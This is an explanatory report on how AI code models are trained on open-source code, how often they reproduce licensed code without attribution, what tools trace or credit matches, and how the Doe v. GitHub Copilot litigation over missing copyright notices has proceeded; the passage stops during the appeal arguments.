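# Open-source code in AI training: copyright, attribution and the companies that close their source

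## What do open-source licences require, and how does training a model touch them?

Open-source software is software whose authors publish the source code, the text that programmers write and read, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it on stated conditions. Since about 2021, companies have also trained language models on this public code and sold the models as tools that write code. The best-known early tool is Copilot, which OpenAI developed with GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs the world's largest hosting service for open-source software. According to the federal appeals ruling in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Ninth Circuit, 2026), programmers who sued over Copilot alleged that its makers trained it on billions of lines of code, including "all available public GitHub repositories". Many authors object that such models reproduce their work without credit, and some companies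 have stopped publishing their source code. Whether the authors have a legal complaint depends on what copyright covers in a program and what each licence requires.

### Copyright in code

Copyright protection begins automatically when an author creates a work and fixes it in some lasting form, such as a file on a disk. Registration is voluntary, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright in General* explains, though authors generally have to register before suing in the United States. A work doesn't have to be novel, be ingenious or have artistic merit to be protected, according to the congressional report that accompanies section 102 of the US copyright statute, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*. A plain function of 40 lines can qualify if its author had real choices about how to write it.

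Copyright covers the programmer's expression, meaning the particular lines of code. Section 102(b) of the U.S. Copyright Act excludes every idea, procedure, process, system and method of operation. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Computer Programs* lists algorithms, functions, logic and system design among the things copyright does not protect. Two programmers who separately write a function that tidies up dates each own their own lines, and neither can stop the other from using theirs. Anyone who copies or adapts the lines needs permission.

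A licence is the copyright holder's permission to change or share a program. The preamble to the *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (AGPL; Open Source Initiative, 2007) describes how developers first assert copyright, then offer the licence. Under clause 9, nothing else gives others the right to change the program or pass it on, so anyone who does either without accepting the licence infringes copyright. By the same logic, code in a public repository with no licence is visible to everyone but not open source.

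*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) settled much of the long-standing uncertainty about whether authors who give code away can enforce conditions on it. Jacobsen ran a group that wrote free software for model railways, and Katzer put some of the group's code into a commercial product without following its licence. The trial court thought the licence so broad that Jacobsen had, at most, a claim for breach of contract. Loeb & Loeb's *Jacobsen v Katzer et al* (2008) reports that the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed and held that the terms were conditions of the copyright licence, not merely promises alongside it. Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v. Katzer* adds that the court vacated the ruling and sent the case back. The difference between a condition and a promise matters because contract damages usually track the loss a claimant can prove, and an author who charges nothing has little loss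 to prove. Copyright law offers stronger remedies, and those listed in Google's open-source guidance include an order to stop, the infringer's profits, legal costs and the impounding of copies.

### What the common licences allow and require

Five licences span the range, from a few permissive paragraphs to a source-available licence that falls outside the definition of open source.

| Licence | Type | What it allows | What it requires |
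|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Permissive | Use, change, share, sublicense and sell | The copyright notice and licence text in all copies or substantial portions |
| Apache 2.0 | Permissive | The same, plus a patent licence from each contributor | With anything shared: the licence text, existing notices, a mark on changed files, and any NOTICE file |
| GPL v3 | Copyleft | Use, change, share and sell; unshared changes can stay private | With anything shared: notices, licence text and source code; the whole of a derivative must carry the GPL |
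| AGPL v3 | Copyleft | The same as the GPL | The GPL's conditions, plus an offer of source code to people who use a modified version over a network |
| Elastic License 2.0 | Source-available | Use, change and share | Notices and terms with every copy; no hosted or managed service built on a substantial set of the features; no bypassing of licence keys |

All five have an attribution condition, and in *Doe v. GitHub* the Ninth Circuit counted attribution among the most common conditions in open-source licences. The wording differs in ways that matter for AI. The Open Source Initiative's text of *The MIT License* requires the notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software" and does not define "substantial". On a literal reading, this includes copies a company keeps to itself. The *Apache License 2.0* (2004), as reproduced in SPDX's standard catalogue of licence texts, attaches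 its duties to redistribution, so a company that copies Apache code onto its own machines and never passes it on has triggered none of them.

Copyleft licences go further because they also cover code that other people add. Linux Magazine's *Free Software Foundation Releases GNU Affero General Public License Version 3* explains that the GPL, the General Public License, lets people modify a program and share the result as long as they give recipients the source. But a company can run a modified GPL program on its own server and let the public use it through a browser without publishing the source, since no user receives a copy. Section 13 of the AGPL requires a company that does this with an AGPL program to offer those users the source. Otherwise the two licences have the same copyleft scope, according to Opensource.com's *Do I need to provide access to source code under the AGPLv3*.

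Source-available licences vary more. Elastic, a search-software company, wrote its licence to forbid one use, offering a competing hosted service. *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024), a survey by the law firm Goodwin, describes two other licences. The Server Side Public License permits a hosted service but requires whoever runs it to publish the code a user would need to run the same service. The Business Source License by default permits only non-production use, and each version of the software becomes open source within four years.

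None of the five licence texts mentions machine learning. A licence also doesn't bind someone who needs no permission to use the code. The AGPL expressly acknowledges fair use, the US defence that model developers rely on.

### From a repository to a suggestion

Suppose a programmer named Lind publishes a 40-line function that converts dates from many formats into one. The code file opens with the comment "Copyright (c) 2016 M. Lind", and a separate LICENSE file contains the MIT licence. Other developers copy the code file into their own projects, and some delete the comment, so the notice can be lost before any AI company is involved.

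A model developer first downloads repositories or a dataset that someone else has assembled. Either way, a complete copy of Lind's function ends up on a new machine. BigCode, an open research collaboration, built The Stack v2, one of the main public datasets. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists its size as 32.1 terabytes, covering more than 600 programming languages.

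Some developers filter by licence at this stage. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), a study of 18 models, reports that Meta limited the code in LLaMA's training data to projects under Apache, BSD and MIT licences, and that the makers of StarCoder 2 excluded copyleft files. The researchers could not confirm whether the other models were trained on GPL code. Lind's function passes such a filter. However, the filter removes only copyleft duties, and every permissive licence it lets through still has an attribution condition.

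The filter also depends on labels that are often wrong. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) matched the files of The Stack v2 against World of Code, an index of more than 26 billion file versions from public projects, to find where files first appeared. Some files had the wrong recorded origin, and some of these brought non-permissively licensed code into the dataset. This happens when a developer pastes a GPL file into a project labelled MIT and the dataset builder relies on that label. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a dataset of open material, notes that The Stack v2 mixes openly licensed and unlicensed work. Its builders kept code only where every licence detected in a repository was open, a stricter rule that still relies on the same detection. Researchers who train on The Stack v2 face the same problem. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*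 (2026) records that the dataset has no single content licence and that users must comply with the original licences, including their attribution clauses.

Lind's name is most likely to disappear in the next step, cleaning. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's whole procedure, which few developers publish. Nearly 75% of the files they had collected were exact duplicates. From each set of duplicates they kept the copy with the most GitHub stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and the latest commit. A second pass removed near-duplicates by the same rule. If a popular project had pasted in Lind's file without the comment, this process would keep that version and remove hers.

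Huang and colleagues then deliberately deleted the copyright notices that opened more than 15% of code files, because they considered the text repetitive and irrelevant to coding and thought it might harm the model's performance. The practice is not unique to them. *Steel-LLM* (2025) lists a ready-made operator in the Data Juicer toolkit that removes copyright notices from the top of code files, alongside others that remove email addresses and links. Most files have no notice at the top, so their only record of authorship is elsewhere in the repository, often in a LICENSE file. The OpenCoder team excluded LICENSE files too, because it kept only file types that belong to programming languages.

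Each round of processing can create a new, sometimes altered, copy of the function. The *InCoder-32B* (2026) pipeline rewrites code into a uniform style, drops outdated blocks and adds plain-English descriptions. If the developer then publishes the cleaned dataset, it is distributing Lind's lines, and the MIT condition clearly applies. Compliance at this stage is poor. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports an audit of 124,278 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. The required licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 5.75% of applications preserved a compliant notice from the model they used. The audit covered the notices of whole datasets and models, which are much easier to keep than the notice of one function among millions.

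Software splits the cleaned text of the function into tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of them, and feeds them to the model in order. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if *p* was 0.5 and about 0.01 if *p* was 0.99. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, by tiny amounts that would have lowered the penalty. OpenCoder's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens from a dataset of about 960 billion, so it processed the average file more than twice. The computer holds a temporary copy of the function each time. The weights don't store Lind's function as a file, but the model may be able to reproduce it, and lawyers dispute whether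 that makes the weights a copy too.

Suppose a function in the training data is 400 tokens long, and the model, once started on it, gives each correct next token a probability of 0.99. If the tool draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, it reproduces the whole function with probability 0.99 to the power of 400, or about 2%. At 0.999 per token, the figure is 67%. A tool that always takes the most likely token reproduces the function every time. Small increases in these probabilities can therefore turn a function the model has roughly learned into one it has memorised, and repetition in the training data is a common cause of such increases. Developers work hard to remove duplicates partly for this reason, but mainly to improve the model.

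Finally, a user types the opening line of a date function, and the tool supplies what the complaint in *Doe v. GitHub* calls the "most statistically likely completion". Usually that is a blend of patterns from many sources. Sometimes it may be Lind's 40 lines, and the plaintiffs gave examples of what they called "essentially verbatim" copies of their own code, without the notices. Lind's notice would be missing because the cleaning removed it and the weights don't record which file a sequence of tokens came from. The user, unaware of Lind, ships the lines in a product, which is another distribution. Whether this breaks the MIT licence depends partly on the word "substantial", which the licence doesn't define. The 40 lines might be Lind's whole project, but if they come from a program of 50,000 lines, it is arguable whether they are a substantial portion.

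### Three separate disputes

People who argue about AI "stealing" open-source code tend to combine three disputes that are better kept separate, because they concern different acts, often by different people.

To train a model, its developer makes complete, deliberate copies of the code. These copies exist even if the model never outputs a line of Lind's function, so no one needs to compare its output with her code to show copying. The dispute is about whether the developer needed her permission and, if so, whether a licence that requires a notice in all copies covers a dataset with the notices stripped out.

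Copying in the output happens later, when a user asks for code, and has to be shown case by case by comparing the output with the original. A function that does the same job in different lines contains none of Lind's protected expression, and the fact that the model trained on her file does not by itself change that. If the lines do match, the user who distributes them may be liable along with the company that supplied the tool.

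An AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs, read files and work through a long task with little supervision, can clone a product without copying any of its code. A user asks it for a replacement that behaves the same way as the original. Programmers did this by hand long before AI. In the careful version, called a clean-room reimplementation, people who have never seen the original code rebuild the program from a description of its behaviour. Copyright doesn't protect function, so the maker of a clone written in new code may have no obligations to the original author. The AGPL's duty to offer source would not apply to such a clone either, because it covers only the program and works based on it. However, it is hard to know whether the code is new, because the agent may open the original source while it works, and the model may already have trained on it.

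A court could therefore hold that training on Lind's 40-line function was lawful and still find that a particular completion infringed her copyright. A developer that had paid for every file in its dataset, and whose model never repeated a line of them, could still sell an agent that rebuilds Lind's whole library in an afternoon.

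## How often do models reproduce licensed code, and can the source be credited?

The number of people who have copied Lind's 40 lines affects whether a coding tool will output them more than her licence does. Models memorise code they process repeatedly, so they are more likely to reproduce a function that hundreds of projects have pasted in than one in a single obscure repository. Measured rates of copying range from nine suggestions in 100,000 to nearly all of a program. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers tested and what they counted as a match.

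### Why models memorise code

GitHub (2021) studied how repetition in the training code affected copying by an early version of Copilot. Nearly 300 employees used the tool in their daily work, and a GitHub engineer compared its Python suggestions with the code it had trained on and judged 41 of them to be real quotations. All 41 came from passages that appeared in at least ten files, and 35 from passages that appeared in more than a hundred. In one case Copilot filled an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a text it had processed more than 700,000 times.

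Studies disagree about how much removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a review, cites experiments in which models trained on raw data output ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) tested the Pythia family of open models and found that deduplication only slightly reduced the total amount of training data that could be extracted. Deduplication is likely to help less with code because it usually compares whole files, and a popular function often appears in hundreds of files that otherwise differ. Copilot processed each file only once in 2021, but it still memorised passages that many files shared.

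Larger models also memorise two to five times more than smaller ones in the same family, according to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), researchers tried to extract training data from StarCoder2, BigCode's family of code models. They recovered 45.5% of their test samples from the version with 15 billion parameters and 38.9% from the version with 3 billion. The kind of text made a bigger difference than model size. They extracted up to 80% of the files that mainly hold data and 75% of the licence texts, which thousands of projects repeat word for word, but only 30% of ordinary code and documentation.

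Whether a model reproduces memorised code depends on the prompt. The StarCoder2 researchers extracted more when they gave the model a longer stretch of the original file, since a long, distinctive opening leaves few plausible continuations. In GitHub's trial, however, Copilot mostly quoted at the start of a file, where the user had written almost nothing. Both results are possible because a model quotes when a memorised continuation is more probable than any alternative, which can happen when the prompt closely matches one source or when the file is nearly empty. Most working programmers spend little of their day in either situation.

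### What counts as a match

An extraction test, like the one on StarCoder2, measures what a model can reproduce when someone deliberately feeds it the beginning of a training file, while a usage study like GitHub's measures what programmers receive. The 45.5% from the extraction test is therefore compatible with the 41 quotations among GitHub's 453,780 suggestions, though people arguing about AI and copyright often cite only the figure that supports their side.

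Researchers also have to decide how close a copy must be to count. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard scheme with four degrees of similarity. An exact clone of Lind's date function has the same code with different spacing or comments. A renamed clone has the same structure, but her variable `raw_date` has become `input`. A near-miss clone has a few statements added, removed or altered. A semantic clone does the same job in a different way. Copyright would normally cover exact and renamed clones but may not cover semantic ones.

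Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, looked for the point at which coincidence stops being a believable explanation. Copyright lawyers call this striking similarity, a resemblance so close that it rules out independent creation. The team used WizardCoder, a model with public training data, and asked it to complete 10,000 Python functions that it had trained on and 10,000 that it had not. Text similarity alone failed to separate the groups, because the model sometimes reproduced a simple unseen function perfectly. So they required four things together:

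- the original function has more than ten lines;
- its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through its logic, is above three;
- the completion scores above 0.6 out of 1 on at least one of three measures of text similarity;
- the two share at least one identical comment.

Only 24 completions met the standard, all from the functions in the training data. A second round with two models produced 33 more, again all from training data. Five developers and three software lawyers then reviewed those 33 pairs without knowing where they came from. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

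The standard makes false accusations unlikely but misses real copies. Xu and colleagues show a 27-line completion that had a text similarity of 0.88 but did not meet the standard, because its logic was too simple and it shared no comments. A model that writes no comments could never meet the standard, however much code it copied.

### What the studies found

LiCoEval, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built on this standard, contains 4,187 Python functions from heavily reused files with a clear licence. The share of strikingly similar completions ranged from 0% to 2.17% across the 14 models they tested. Among the best coding models at the time, it was 0.88% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 1.12% for GPT-4o and 2.01% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The median function came from a file that appeared in 54 projects. Because the benchmark uses such widely reused code, its rates would be far too high as estimates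 for everyday programming.

*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared more than 70,000 methods (functions attached to a type of object) written by ChatGPT with copyleft code. In the worst case, 3.35% potentially violated a copyleft licence. When the prompt contained only the method's opening line and its descriptive comment, the output differed substantially from the existing code.

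All such figures depend on the collection of code searched. OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025) describes work by Oscar Goñi, a systems engineer who compared model output with the database of SCANOSS, a company that makes open-source scanning tools. That database is 35 times larger than the one behind LiCoEval, according to *LLM-generated code and open source license compliance*, a summary of the work. Goñi concluded that similarity may be more common than earlier results indicated. However, a larger database produces more coincidental matches as well as finding more copies, and telling them apart would require a test like WizardCoder's unseen functions.

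Copying matters more with coding agents because they write whole programs. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, gave 13 models 186 tasks, each based on a real GitHub project. The agent received a written specification and an empty workspace but had no internet access, so it could not look up the original. The researchers then measured overlap, the share of all runs of 12 consecutive tokens in the agent's code that also appeared in the original project.

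| Model | Tasks solved | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% overlap | Tasks above 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
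| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11.1% | 0 | 0 |

The five models missing from the table also had no task above 50%. Some overlap occurs without copying, since programmers share idioms and the specification fixes some of the wording. Eight models never went above about 33%, which gives a rough idea of how much overlap to expect from these causes, and 98% is well above that. The measure shows the share of the agent's code that came from the original, and the agents usually wrote much shorter programs, so 98% doesn't mean that the model reproduced nearly the whole project. It also compares each program with only one project, so it misses code copied from any other.

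GPT-5.6 Sol solved more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 and showed almost no sign of recall, so a model can be capable without copying heavily. Copying didn't help much either. On the tasks with more than 50% overlap, Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than on the rest, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. Ding and colleagues don't explain why models differ so widely. Training data, deduplication and later training could all contribute.

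### One developer's year

GitHub's trial is old, but it is still useful for estimating what one programmer would encounter because it recorded ordinary work. It covered 453,780 suggestions over 396 user-weeks (weeks in which one person actively used Copilot for Python), or about 1,146 suggestions per person per week. Over a 46-week working year, that is roughly 52,700 suggestions.

The engineer first kept every suggestion that shared at least 60 consecutive "words" with the training code, counting punctuation marks as words. That is about six lines of code, at an average of about ten words per line. This left 473 suggestions, or 185 after removing near-repeats of the same event. The engineer then set aside 144 that were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the one obvious way to do a common task, which left the 41 quotations.

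| What counts as a match | Matches in the trial | Expected for one developer in 46 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap of 60 or more words | 473 | 55 |
| The same, without repeats | 185 | 21 |
| Quotations, after removing lists, repetitive text and standard solutions | 41 | 5 |
| Quotations of passages found in 10 to 100 files | 6 | 0.7 |

Each expected figure is the number of matches divided by 396 and multiplied by 46. For quotations, GitHub's 95% confidence interval is one every 7 to 13 weeks, or 3.5 to 6.6 a year. GitHub's current tool uses a looser definition of a match, comparing about 150 characters, perhaps four lines, and GitHub tells users that matches with public code typically occur in under 1% of suggestions. At that rate, the same developer would see up to 527 matches a year, most of them probably trivial.

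Developers reject many of these suggestions. If our developer accepted a quarter of them, and accepted quotations at the same rate, about 1.2 quotations a year would enter the code, and the chance of at least one in a year would be around 70%. LiCoEval's prompts come from files that many projects have copied, so it would be a mistake to apply its 1.12% rate for GPT-4o to all 52,700 suggestions, which would give 590 strikingly similar functions.

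For an author such as Lind, the risk per user matters less than the total number of quotations across all users. The trial found no quotation of a passage that occurred in fewer than ten files, but finding none in 396 weeks is still fairly compatible with a true rate of one every 132 weeks. GitHub (2023) reported that more than a million developers had used Copilot. If a million people each worked 46 weeks a year, that rate would mean almost 350,000 quotations of rarely copied code a year. The real number could also be zero, and the trial was too small to distinguish between the two.

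For agents, the result of the same calculation depends mainly on the model. Someone who asked an agent for 50 programs a year, each resembling an existing public project, could expect about eight to have more than half their code in the original project if the agent ran on Claude Fable 5, and none if it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's specifications all describe existing projects, so these figures overstate the risk for someone building something new.

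### Can a model name the licence?

A user who receives copied code could still comply with its licence if the model named the licence correctly. Xu and colleagues asked each model for the licence whenever its completion was strikingly similar to existing code. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 69%, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was never right. GPT-4o was right more often on permissive licences, at 85%.

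Apache 2.0 covers 2,596 of the 3,073 permissively licensed functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would be right on about 84% of them. The models' accuracy on these functions is therefore little evidence that they knew where the code came from. Copyleft functions are a better test, because guessing Apache is always wrong for them. The 14 models together produced 25 strikingly similar copies of copyleft functions and named the licence correctly for two, both produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

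Xu and colleagues speculate that some companies filter out admissions about copyleft code. A simpler explanation is that developers often remove notices and LICENSE files before training, as the OpenCoder team did, so the model is never trained on the code and its terms together. A model can therefore recite the full text of the GPL without being able to identify which functions it covers. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the licence and placing it after the code during training, because a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

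Their overall compliance score is less useful than the individual figures. It gives a weight of one to avoiding copies, two to naming permissive licences and four to naming copyleft licences, and it counts a missing accuracy figure as perfect. Judging by the published scores, the amount of copying enters as a raw percentage, so a model that copied 2% of the functions would lose only 0.003 points out of 1 compared with one that copied nothing. The copyleft component, which has the most weight, is based on at most six examples per model. Ding and colleagues tested much newer models and measured copying, but did not ask about licences.

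### What the remedies catch and miss

Model developers can filter code by licence before training on it. Software scans each repository for licence texts, compares them with known licences and drops whatever falls outside an approved list. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, BigCode used this method for The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and cut more than 102 terabytes of raw code to 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code. BigCode also let developers check whether the dataset contained their repositories and ask for them to be removed from later versions.

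This kind of opt-out puts the work on authors, many of whom have never heard of the dataset. It cannot change a model that has already trained on an earlier version. It also doesn't remove copies of the code in other people's accounts, so if somebody forked Lind's repository (made their own copy to develop further) or pasted her function into another project, that copy would remain.

The filter has a similar weakness, because it treats a fork that has lost its licence file as unlicensed code. A strict filter drops such code, but a lax one keeps it, and *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026) notes that model developers have trained on unlicensed code. Xu and colleagues also found copyleft code in the data behind WizardCoder, often because a file's licence differed from its repository's. They credit StarCoder2's stricter, file-by-file filter for its lack of copyleft matches, but their evidence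 is thin because StarCoder2 produced only 13 strikingly similar functions. If those functions had been copyleft at the same rate as the other models', there would still have been about a 45% chance of no copyleft matches.

Other tools check the output. GitHub's *Preview*, a post about planned features, describes a filter from June 2022 that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. But a filter that looks for matching text can miss a copy with a few changed names. Xu and colleagues cite the developer T. Davis, who complained in October 2022 that Copilot still produced large chunks of Davis's code with the filter on, without credit or the LGPL, a copyleft licence for libraries. GitHub acknowledges that some products have no blocking mode.

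Blocking also discards code that the user could lawfully reuse with a credit, so GitHub added code referencing, which shows the match instead. It searches an index of all public repositories on GitHub for the suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters. If it finds a match, it records the addresses of the matching files and any licence it detected. In an editor, it logs these details once the user accepts the suggestion. For Copilot's cloud agent, they appear in the session log.

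The feature works only for people who read those logs. According to GitHub's documentation, it doesn't check suggestions that the user has altered, and its index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so it can miss new code and code from deleted repositories.

A match also doesn't identify the author. One of GitHub's published sample logs shows a solution to FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise, with two matching files, one with no recognised licence and the other under GPL version 3. Thousands of people have written this solution, so neither file's owner is likely to be its source. Lind's function does have an original author, but the tool might list ten projects that pasted it in, each with its own licence, and leave out her original. A conscientious user would then credit the wrong person and might follow the wrong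 terms.

Output tracing aims to find the training text that most resembles a particular output. Winnowing, a long-established technique, reduces code to fingerprints. It removes spaces and comments, cuts the remaining text into overlapping pieces of five characters, and converts each piece into a number. It then slides a window of four numbers along the sequence and keeps the smallest number in each window as a fingerprint. To compare two snippets, it divides the number of fingerprints they share by the number of different fingerprints across both. Two snippets with 20 fingerprints each and 15 in common score 15 out of 25, or 0.6. Renaming one variable changes only the fingerprints around that name, so the rest still match.

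Comparing every output with billions of files this way takes too long, so Gurioli and colleagues added a faster first step. Their model converts each snippet into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar snippets getting similar lists, and a database retrieves the 100 nearest. Winnowing then ranks only those. In a search among 100,000 snippets with some names replaced, the combined method did about as well as Winnowing alone on fragments of 30 tokens. On fragments of 60 tokens or more, it ranked the true source higher, improving the ranking score by up to 5.4%. Training sets are at least ten thousand times larger than this test collection, and each added snippet could produce a false match.

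The method also needs the training data, which most commercial developers keep secret. This is one argument for laws that would make them disclose it. The team deliberately limited the search to exact and renamed copies. Once a model has rewritten several statements of Lind's function, the result could be an altered copy of her code or a mixture of fifty similar functions, and there may be no single source to find. Failing to find a source doesn't prove that the code is original. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) makes this point about agents that rewrite whole repositories.

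## What did the courts decide in the GitHub Copilot case?

In November 2022, programmers filed *Doe v. GitHub*, a proposed class action over Copilot. They mainly accused GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI of passing on their code without the authors' names, copyright notices and licence terms. They did not claim copyright infringement. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled against them on the missing notices, because a tool that writes new code without a notice has not "removed" one. The judges did not decide whether a developer breaks the law by deleting notices before training, and two contract claims remain.

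### Why the programmers relied on the notices

Section 1202 of the 1998 DMCA protects copyright management information (CMI). In Lind's date function, the CMI is her name, the line "Copyright (c) 2016 M. Lind" and the terms of the MIT licence. Section 1202(b) makes it unlawful to "intentionally remove or alter any" CMI, or to distribute copies of a work knowing that someone removed the CMI without permission.

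Both rules also require that the person know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. Someone who deletes Lind's comment to shorten a private file, with no reason to expect that anybody will copy the file illegally, does not meet this requirement.

The section has two advantages for open-source authors over an ordinary infringement claim. They can seek damages without having registered their copyright, as OpenAI (2025) pointed out in its appeal brief. They can also recover $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation without proving a loss, while the equivalent damages for ordinary infringement are capped at $30,000 for a whole work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

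These sums could grow quickly. GitHub's 2021 trial implies about five quotations per developer per year. If a million developers each received five, and a court counted every one as a violation, the minimum damages would be $12.5 billion. Most of those quotations would probably not meet the knowledge condition, and by the time of the appeal the programmers wanted only an injunction on this claim. Still, the potential damages help explain why technology companies took the case so seriously.

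### How the case reached the appeals court

Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court in Northern California issued his first ruling in May 2023. A federal court can hear a case only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury or faces one, a requirement known as standing. The programmers had given examples of Copilot's output matching licensed code, but none of them had written that code. The law firm Skadden (2023) explains that Tigar found this insufficient to show an injury. He therefore ruled that the programmers could not seek money.

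Tigar also dismissed several other claims, including fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. But the core of the notice claim survived this ruling. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (2024) reports that he accepted that the programmers had properly alleged that the companies designed their programs to remove CMI from the output.

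The programmers then added a fifth plaintiff and gave examples of Copilot reproducing code that three of them had written. They also alleged that Copilot's output is often a verbatim copy but "even more often it is a modification", a statement that later hurt them and that Tigar quoted in the Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). By "modification" they meant either a near-identical copy with trivial differences or a version that recreated the same algorithm.

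The notice claim failed in 2024 because of those differences. Tigar applied the "identicality requirement", a rule some other district courts had used, under which a copy without the notice can violate section 1202(b) only if it is otherwise identical to the original. The programmers amended their complaint again, but in June Tigar agreed with the companies that it still contained no example of an identical copy, and he dismissed the claim for good.

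Read literally, the rule is easy to avoid. Someone who copied Lind's file and deleted her comment could owe up to $25,000 under section 1202, but would owe nothing if they also renamed `raw_date` to `input`.

Losing parties usually have to wait until a case ends before they appeal. On 27 September 2024 Tigar let the programmers appeal immediately on whether section 1202(b) covers only the removal of CMI from "an identical copy of a work". The law firm Venable (2024) notes that this was one of the first questions about AI that a district court had sent up for early appeal. The Ninth Circuit agreed to take the question that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Takes up Key Issue in OpenAI Coding Copyright Case* (2024).

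### The arguments on appeal

By the summer of 2025 neither side was defending the strict identicality rule. The programmers' *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) quotes GitHub and Microsoft rejecting a "rigid identicality requirement" and OpenAI accepting that identicality was "not dispositive". The programmers argued that this should decide the appeal in their favour, because Tigar had dismissed their claim under a rule that both sides now considered wrong. They also objected that no trial judge had considered the companies' new theory, which treated identicality as a "weighty factor".

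OpenAI replied that the rule had only ever been shorthand for the difference between removing a notice and failing to add one. Someone who deletes a notice from an existing work usually leaves the rest alone, so the two versions match, while someone who writes a new work usually introduces differences. If a programmer reads Lind's function, remembers it and types it into a new file without her name, then on OpenAI's argument the programmer may have infringed her copyright but has not removed a notice, because the new file never had one. OpenAI argued that Copilot was in the same position.

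The programmers answered that the companies had downloaded files with notices and that Copilot later produced the same code without them. They argued that the notices must therefore have been removed, either while the training data was being prepared or while Copilot was producing its output. They denied asking for a general right to credit. They also argued that a plaintiff should not have to prove in the complaint how closely a copy matches the original, because that is a matter for evidence at trial.

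The line between removing a copyright notice and omitting one is less clear than OpenAI suggested. If someone tapes over the notice on a page and photocopies it, the copy has never carried a notice, yet most people would say that the person removed it. The programmers in effect compare Copilot to the photocopier, while OpenAI compares it to a programmer with a good memory. Neither comparison is exact, because a model doesn't have Lind's file in front of it when it generates code, but it can reproduce every token of her function if it has memorised it.

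The companies and their supporters also warned about the consequences of a ruling for the programmers. OpenAI argued that if every similar work that lacked the original's notice violated section 1202, nearly every infringement claim would bring a second claim, and claimants could avoid the registration rules. Mealey's *Microsoft, GitHub Respond To Coders’ AI Appeal; Amici Warn Of ‘Super-Copyright’* (2025) reports that GitHub and Microsoft called the likely results "staggering" and that four supporting briefs raised concerns about a "super-copyright" and dubious litigation.

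Two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and CCIA, filed one of the four briefs (*Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2025). EFF and Public Knowledge (2025), which campaign for digital rights, filed another. They were concerned about internet users as well as AI companies, since people who quote, adapt and share others' work often leave notices out. The other two came from a group of intellectual property professors and from Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely.

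The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an association of scientific publishers supported the programmers, according to the list of briefs in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. Many of their members have similar complaints about AI companies training on books and articles, so a broad reading of section 1202 would have helped them too.

The companies also argued that the programmers had no standing to sue. OpenAI said the injury was hypothetical, because nobody outside the lawsuit had been shown to have received the programmers' code, and manufactured, because the programmers had obtained their examples by prompting Copilot themselves. It added that an injunction could no longer repair the loss of notices in training. The programmers responded that removing a notice is itself an injury, that Copilot was still reproducing code, and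 that the Supreme Court allows people to expose a violation by testing for it.

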